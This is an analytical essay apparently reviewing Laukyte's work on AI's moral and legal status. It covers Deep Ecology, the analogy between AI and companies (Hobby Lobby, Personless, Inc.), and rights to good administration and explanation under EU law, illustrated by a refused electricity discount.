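Laukyte then extends the protection of diversity to artificial entities. She suggests that they add to the variety of life forms, and that there seems to be no vital need that would justify reducing it. One awkward consequence is that the third principle would make it wrong for a developer to delete an outdated model to save storage costs, since this is not a vital need. The machines may also reduce diversity elsewhere. Environmental ethicists often complain, as Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj note, that making artefacts uses up natural resources and using them causes pollution. Laukyte accepts that AI is partly a product of the economic model that Deep Ecologists want to change, though she hopes it can also contribute to sustainability.

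She admits that the principle against interference fits AI worst. Humans make AI and remain closely involved in everything it does, so it is hard to say where interference begins, and she recommends judging case by case. The difficulty seems deeper, because a forest can grow without foresters, while an AI system does not exist until developers train it. Once it exists, a duty not to interfere would count against correcting its mistakes.

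Laukyte's reasoning becomes human-centred again when she turns to the quality of life. She writes that AI could improve it by relieving humans of tasks with no inherent value. That may well be true, but it is a reason to value AI for its use to us, and Deep Ecology was supposed to replace that kind of reason.

### Neither alive nor natural

One of the two objections Laukyte considers is that Deep Ecology suits living or sentient beings, and AI is neither. She replies that Deep Ecologists already give moral consideration to mountains, and that AI might develop a new kind of sentience. She also questions checking an entity against a list of required properties. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel look instead at the relations between humans and machines. On this view, a household robot could deserve different treatment from an industrial one because of its place in people's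 lives.

Laukyte's example of a relational argument comes from Finland, where the Talvivaara nickel mine polluted nearby lakes. The philosopher Teea Kortetmäki held that the lakes themselves deserved consideration because people had special relations to them as places, and she did not base her argument on damage to health or wildlife. Laukyte thinks people form similar relations with the artificial world, and even more so with AI.

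These replies are in tension. For a Deep Ecologist, a lake that nobody has ever visited has as much value as one beside a village, but if special relations are what count, the unvisited lake loses its claim. Laukyte notices a different tension, which is that the eight principles themselves look rather like a checklist. She answers that the central insight is that we share an environment with other entities. But sharing an environment with something is a much weaker relation than the one between the Finnish villagers and their lakes.

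The other objection is that humans may use AI as they like because they created it, whereas they did not create nature. Laukyte answers that people also created many dog breeds, and that this does not entitle anyone to treat those dogs however they please. She proposes that humans think of themselves as stewards with a duty of care, although she knows that Deep Ecologists dislike the idea of stewardship.

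The dogs are a good counterexample to the idea that making something settles how one may treat it. But they don't show that a made thing without feelings deserves consideration, because the obvious reason not to kick a bulldog is that it hurts the bulldog.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj make the same point against environmental ethicists, who almost all exclude artefacts. Their example is the xenobot, a tiny machine that scientists build from the stem cells of frog embryos. An evolutionary algorithm generates designs and selects those that perform best at a given task. Researchers have reported that xenobots move in water, heal after damage and, in one version, reproduce. So an artefact can do much of what living things do. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj conclude that it would be wrong, without a good reason, to stop xenobots from exercising these capacities, even though they are probably not sentient.

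They add that human activity now affects the whole planet, which makes it hard to separate nature from technology, and that Western ethicists have neglected other traditions. In Shinto, for instance, both artifacts and natural objects can have a spirit. They also report disagreement within these traditions. Some writers on the African philosophy of ubuntu would give robots moral standing, while others would refuse it where it interfered with human relations.

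The xenobot is a better case than the dog for showing that artefacts can matter morally without sentience, but it is made of living cells. An environmental ethicist could grant it moral standing for that reason and still exclude every silicon machine.

### What excludes a toaster

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj reconstruct Laukyte's 2019 argument from five premises: Deep Ecologists already give moral consideration to nonliving things; AI is a nonliving form of life in the same sense; the whole environment, including its parts, has value in itself; technology is part of our environment; and no deep division separates nature from what humans build. None of these premises depends on intelligence. If a river can be a "form of life", it is hard to see why a toaster can't, and toasters and cars are also parts of our environment. People have relations with these objects too, and many car owners are more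 attached to an old car than to any chatbot.

Laukyte uses her definitions to limit which entities her argument covers. They have general-purpose intelligence that resembles human intelligence, can interact socially, and behave in ways that let us ascribe emotions to them. This excludes toasters and cars. It would also have excluded nearly every machine of 2019, and she wrote that such entities had yet to be created. Today's general-purpose chatbots come much closer, since they work across many subjects and converse in ways that lead some users to credit them with feelings.

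If the definition only sets the topic of the chapter, the argument still applies to toasters, and Laukyte has just chosen not to discuss them. If it determines who deserves consideration, then properties decide the matter after all, and she needs to explain why these ones count. Resemblance to human intelligence is an especially odd criterion for a critic of human exceptionalism to choose. No river would meet it, and it is close to the test that Nussbaum rejects when Wise applies it to chimpanzees.

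One could also accept that a toaster deserves moral consideration. Hoły-Łuczaj has argued in earlier work that all physical artefacts do, because humans can affect them and they have an interest in continuing to exist. She excludes digital artefacts because they have no physical integrity to damage. Her view would therefore extend moral consideration to a toaster but not to a chatbot, which is almost the reverse of what Laukyte wants.

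Accepting the toaster would be less strange if it counted for very little. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj borrow a distinction from the philosopher Benjamin Hale between whether a thing deserves consideration, what we should consider about it, and how much weight this should have. Laukyte could use it to say that a toaster deserves a little thought before we throw it away, and that a socially capable AI deserves much more. But she says she doesn't aim to rank entities by moral worth. Without some ranking, a hospital in a power cut couldn't use her approach to decide whether to supply the ventilators or the server that runs its AI receptionist. Whoever does the ranking will probably ask which entities can suffer.

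### Robot rights and human welfare

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue that the whole debate is a mistake, because robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights or be denied them. In their view, humans live through their bodies and among other people, and technology is part of how they do it. A blind person's cane, for example, matters because of the person using it. They observe that people can fall in love with a car or an espresso machine. This may be a reason to look after the machine, out of respect for those who made it or gave it to them, but it does not give the machine rights. They criticise Coeckelbergh for concluding that, because people may see robots as "intelligent others", this view is as valid as seeing them as mere machines.

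This directly challenges Laukyte's relational reply. She can answer that a chatbot, unlike an espresso machine, responds to its user, but then she is relying on a property of the chatbot again.

They also object to arguments that present robots as the next group to emancipate after enslaved people and women, saying that the comparison dehumanises those people. Laukyte comes close to such an argument when she asks whether AI could count as "marginalized" or "oppressed", words she takes from environmental ethics. Oppressing someone means treating them in a way that is bad for them, so describing AI as oppressed already assumes that it has a welfare.

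Their practical complaint is that talk of imaginary future machines draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do, such as biased decisions, exploited labour and lost privacy, which falls mostly on the least privileged. They treated general AI as a fantasy of technology enthusiasts, and that part of the complaint is weaker now that machines have become far more capable. But their view of what it takes to hold rights does not depend on capability, and progress has not made the harms to people any less real.

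Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj reply that the debate is worth having "lest legislators and corporations write our future for us". This is a fair answer to the charge of uselessness, since companies have strong reasons to decide for themselves what their machines are owed. But it does not answer the complaint about priorities, because someone denied a loan by a biased program has a grievance now, whatever philosophers later decide about the program.

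## Treating AI as an intelligent machine and protecting people's rights

Until 2019 Laukyte mainly looked for reasons to give machines rights. She often used the company as a model, for instance in *Stairway to personhood* (2018), a talk in Jerusalem, and in the 2019 conference paper "AI as a Legal Person". In *The intelligent machine* she still thinks companies and AI are alike, but draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks lawyers made a mistake with companies and should not repeat it with AI.

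Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers originally kept legal persons separate from human persons, but they did not maintain the separation.
2. As a result, companies have used the label "person" to claim and gain rights that belong to humans.
3. Giving AI the same label would probably have the same result.
4. Companies and AI both resemble intelligent machines more than they resemble persons.
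5. So lawyers should think of both as intelligent machines.

### Hobby Lobby and the label "person"

Laukyte's example of a company gaining a human right is *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2014. Federal rules required Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, to cover contraception in its employee health plan, and the family that owns the chain objected to four of the methods on religious grounds. A federal statute protects a "person" against certain burdens on the exercise of religion. The Court ruled five to four for the company, holding that a business with only a few owners can count as such a person.

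Laukyte thinks the metaphor of the person made this possible. If the owners and the company are all persons, there is no obvious obstacle to giving them the same right. By that logic, she argues, a company could claim any human right.

Courts don't always take this reasoning that far, however. In 2011 the telephone company AT&T tried to stop a federal agency from releasing documents about it. AT&T cited an exemption for "personal privacy" and pointed out that the statute defined "person" to include companies. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument because people do not ordinarily use "personal" to describe companies. So the label "person" makes such claims easier to bring, but judges can still reject them.

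The majority in *Hobby Lobby* also relied heavily on the owners, reasoning that protecting the company's religious freedom protects the people who own and control it. Laukyte finds this ironic, since a company was meant to exist separately from its owners and now gains human rights through them. But this suggests a different diagnosis from hers, which is that the Court failed to insist on the separation. If it had, the owners' beliefs would not have counted as the company's. Calling the company a machine would not solve that problem, because people own machines too.

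AI companies can already make a similar argument. In 2025 Character Technologies, which a mother had sued over her son's suicide, argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. The company could argue this without claiming that the chatbot was a person, though the judge was not prepared to accept the argument at such an early stage of the case.

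### A company without people

Laukyte takes the metaphor of the intelligent machine from Meir Dan-Cohen, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, who applied it to companies in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. Dan-Cohen imagines a company that buys back all its shares, so that nobody owns it, and then replaces its managers and workers with computers. Personless, Inc., as he calls it, still makes goods, signs contracts and earns money.

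Dan-Cohen thinks the law may protect a right because individuals should be free to run their own lives, or because the right promotes social welfare. He thinks social welfare can justify companies' rights, but individual freedom generally can't. Suppose Personless, Inc. makes chairs. Society has good reason to let it own timber and sue customers who don't pay, since otherwise it couldn't supply chairs. But a right to religious freedom would be pointless, because the company contains nobody with a conscience to protect.

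Dan-Cohen leaves some room for claims based on freedom. He discusses whether companies might have "derivative" rights of this kind, a debate that Laukyte mentions but leaves aside. Hobby Lobby could try to defend its victory this way, as protecting the family's own freedom, but Personless, Inc. has no family behind it.

Laukyte describes Personless, Inc. as having rights only under private law, which covers dealings such as sales and loans, and only if those rights have some connection with its goals. The restriction to private law seems too strict. If the tax office demanded ten times what the company owed, a right to challenge the bill would serve the company's goals as directly as a right to sue a customer. The right to challenge a tax bill belongs to public law, but refusing it would not protect any human from the company.

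Personless, Inc. would still be a legal person in the ordinary legal sense, because it has rights and duties of its own. Laukyte's proposal would change how a company argues for a right. The company would have to show what good the right does, and could no longer argue that it is a person and that persons have this right. This is an improvement, but it leaves open whether an AI system that is not a company should own money or make contracts.

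Laukyte quotes an anonymous reviewer's remark that you cannot hold a watermill liable for killing a fish. If AI is a machine in that sense, someone else has to be liable, such as the manufacturer, whom EU law makes liable for defective products. But companies have their own money, and people need to be able to sue them directly. So lawyers who called both AI and companies machines would still have to treat them differently when something went wrong.

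The difference becomes harder to maintain if an AI system runs a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already makes this possible. A founder could set up a limited liability company, put an AI system in control through its operating agreement, and then leave. Laukyte notes that such a company would have rights under public as well as private law, unlike Personless, Inc. She also reports Thomas Burri's argument that if one EU member state recognised an AI-driven company, the others would have to recognise it too, because companies can establish themselves anywhere in the Union. AI could then acquire a company's rights without any legislature deciding that it should. Dan-Cohen's limits would be most useful here, but they would have to apply to the company, since the AI system would hold no rights in its own name.

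### Abilities, purposes and the meaning of "intelligent"

Laukyte's change of mind also affects how she would choose an AI system's rights. In a note, she distinguishes tailoring rights to what the holder can do, as in the capabilities approach, from tailoring them to the purposes the holder is meant to serve. Her 2017 enabling rights were tailored to abilities, but her 2021 view that robots are, for now, more means than ends favours tailoring rights to purposes.

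The school's purchasing agent, for instance, would have a case for the right to conclude sales in its own name under the first approach but not under the second, because it can serve its purpose without that right.

Laukyte warns that if AI serves only profit and not the good of society, we can expect it to follow the same course as companies. Changing its legal label would not prevent this, because a machine can maximise profit at people's expense whether or not the law calls it a person.

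Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, calls the metaphor "somewhat unhelpful" for settling the status of AI. She points out that there is no agreed definition of intelligence and that our ability to detect it in others is limited. For example, Laukyte cites in a note the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that real intelligence requires mobility, acute vision and the ability to carry out survival-related tasks in a changing environment. A chatbot does not meet these requirements because it cannot move about, and a company can see only through its staff.

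This objection is weaker than it might seem, because Laukyte's conclusion depends mostly on AI systems being machines. If companies and AI systems are not persons, they cannot claim human rights as persons, however intelligent they are. A definition of intelligence would matter much more if lawyers had to decide which machines should get the limited rights of Personless, Inc. and which should be treated like the watermill.

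Mocanu prefers to adapt partial legal capacity, a concept from German civil law that lets an entity hold some rights and duties without the full set. She would treat legal personhood as a matter of degree. In practice, this could give an AI system much the same rights as Personless, Inc., so she and Laukyte may disagree mainly about the name. Laukyte has a reason to care about the name, since companies have used it to ask for more rights. But a statute that listed an AI system's rights and excluded all others would probably give better protection than a change of name.

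### The right to good administration

If AI remains a machine, the people it affects need rights against whoever uses it. Laukyte has written about this mainly in connection with government. *Blockchain and the Right to Good Administration* (2023) starts from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles every person to have the EU's institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. The institutions must hear people before taking a measure against them, let them see their files, subject to confidentiality, and give reasons for decisions. They must also compensate people for any damage they cause and answer letters in whichever treaty language the writer used.

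"Every person" includes companies, which rely on these rights when the Commission investigates them for price fixing. Because these are public-law rights, Personless, Inc. would lack them, even though hearing a company before fining it makes the decision more likely to be correct.

Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. Laukyte points out that the constitutions of member states such as Spain, Italy and Lithuania also reflect the right to good administration, and that good administration is a general principle of EU law. National authorities must respect that principle when they apply EU law. But most welfare decisions apply national law, so a person who has lost a benefit will usually need national rules that give the same protection as Article 41.

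Laukyte thinks the right arises from the state's duty to administer well, and doubts that a state could be democratic without guaranteeing it. She finds no equivalent right in the United States. The constitutional guarantee of due process applies there only to people who already have an entitlement, such as someone who qualifies for food stamps under the statute. It does not help people applying for a benefit if officials have complete discretion over it.

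### A refused electricity discount

Laukyte gives the example of someone who applies for a discount on their electricity bill. Suppose Marta, a pensioner, applies and the software refuses her because a database still lists her son, who moved out last year, as living with her, and his wages put the household over the income limit. The right to be heard would let her point out that he had moved out before the refusal took effect. Access to her file would show her the outdated entry. A proper statement of reasons would mention her son's wages, since "income too high" wouldn't tell her whose income had been counted. If the refusal had already cost her money, she could ask for compensation.

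Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, also considers a fully automated welfare decision and compares it with a licensing procedure that is only partly automated. She finds that legal systems increasingly accept AI in administration but agree on the need to preserve these basic guarantees.

Laukyte suggests that a blockchain could help enforce them. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies, which makes it very hard to change an old entry unnoticed. The welfare office would record each step of Marta's case, and both Marta and the ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the administration, could follow it. If the office recorded a refusal but no hearing, the gap would be visible and should trigger an alarm.

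This would be useful against an office that ignores applicants or loses their papers. But the record would show only that a hearing took place, not whether the official listened. Laukyte acknowledges that a blockchain can store the administration's reasons but can't supply them. She also notes, in discussing land registries, that a blockchain guarantees that a title is authentic, not that it is accurate. The same is true of the entry about Marta's son. If the program that stops her discount runs on the blockchain as a "smart contract", which takes effect automatically when certain conditions are met, there may be no authority able to halt it.

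An ordinary database that the ombudsman could inspect would provide many of the same benefits. A blockchain's main advantage is that the office could not secretly rewrite a case's history. Even this is less certain if the government controls the network because, as Laukyte says, a governing authority might decide to alter the blocks.

She makes the related point that using blockchains to trace working conditions in supply chains does not prevent illegal labour. She later returned to supply chains in an article on AI and freedom from slavery, co-written with Lorena María Arismendy Mengual for the journal issue *Inteligencia Artificial y Derechos Humanos* (2024).

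### When nobody can explain the decision

An authority's duty to give reasons is hardest to fulfil when its own staff don't understand the software. María Estrella Gutiérrez David describes an Italian case in the *Indiana Journal of Global Legal Studies* (2023). The education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and it sent some from Puglia and Calabria, in the south, to the province of Milan. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that the judge must be able to examine both the algorithm and the data that went into it. The whole procedure was invalid because nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts.

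A lower court had already ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. The experts who examined it found that the ministry had not supplied the structure of the database the program used and had locked some files. They therefore had to copy the code by hand, up to 29,600 lines for the first phase alone. Access to the code was not enough to explain why a particular teacher had to move.

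An explanation of one person's result can also leave out the main problem. When England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had proposed, and lowered nearly 40 per cent of them. Gutiérrez David reports that the share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but only 2 at state schools. A student could have received a full account of her own grade without learning about this difference. Ofqual had published how the model worked, but it refused to release the changes for each school until the Information Commissioner decided against it.

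Sanchez-Graells, in *Resh(AI)ping good administration*, argues that the guarantees of good administration should have a collective dimension and should apply earlier in decision-making, before any individual is directly affected. In Marta's case, this might mean checking the database for outdated household records before the software refused anyone.

### Human review and the right to an explanation

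Marta may also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines* (2023), Laukyte discusses Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. She sees it as protecting people from becoming mere objects of data processing. Unlike Article 41, it also binds private companies, so it would help someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software.

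There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last could cover much of welfare administration. Laukyte is more worried by the word "solely", because a decision may no longer count as fully automated if an official signs off on the software's refusal. The signature makes the decision look legitimate without necessarily improving it.

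The EU's Court of Justice reduced this problem in December 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same may be true of a welfare office's software if staff almost always follow it, but Marta would have to find out how often they don't.

Laukyte also discusses a Spanish law of 2015 that generally lets natural persons choose whether to deal with public authorities electronically. She explains that it is meant to include people who lack the equipment or skills. Companies have to use the electronic route, so lawmakers have managed to keep this right for humans. The law would let Marta apply on paper, although a clerk could still type her answers into the same software.

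Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. However, Article 86 does not give Marta a hearing before the decision or require anyone to change it.

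She may also have to wait for this right, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in the earliest cases to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so claimants probably can't use it before then.

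Even after that date, the Act may not cover the software that refused Marta. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which may include a program that compares household income with a fixed limit. Ofqual's algorithm did not use machine learning either. Lancos, in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, describes the protection that the GDPR and the AI Act give against algorithmic decisions as fragmented and incomplete. The rights in Article 41 do not depend on how the software works, so national rules modelled on them would protect her whether or not a court regarded the program as AI.
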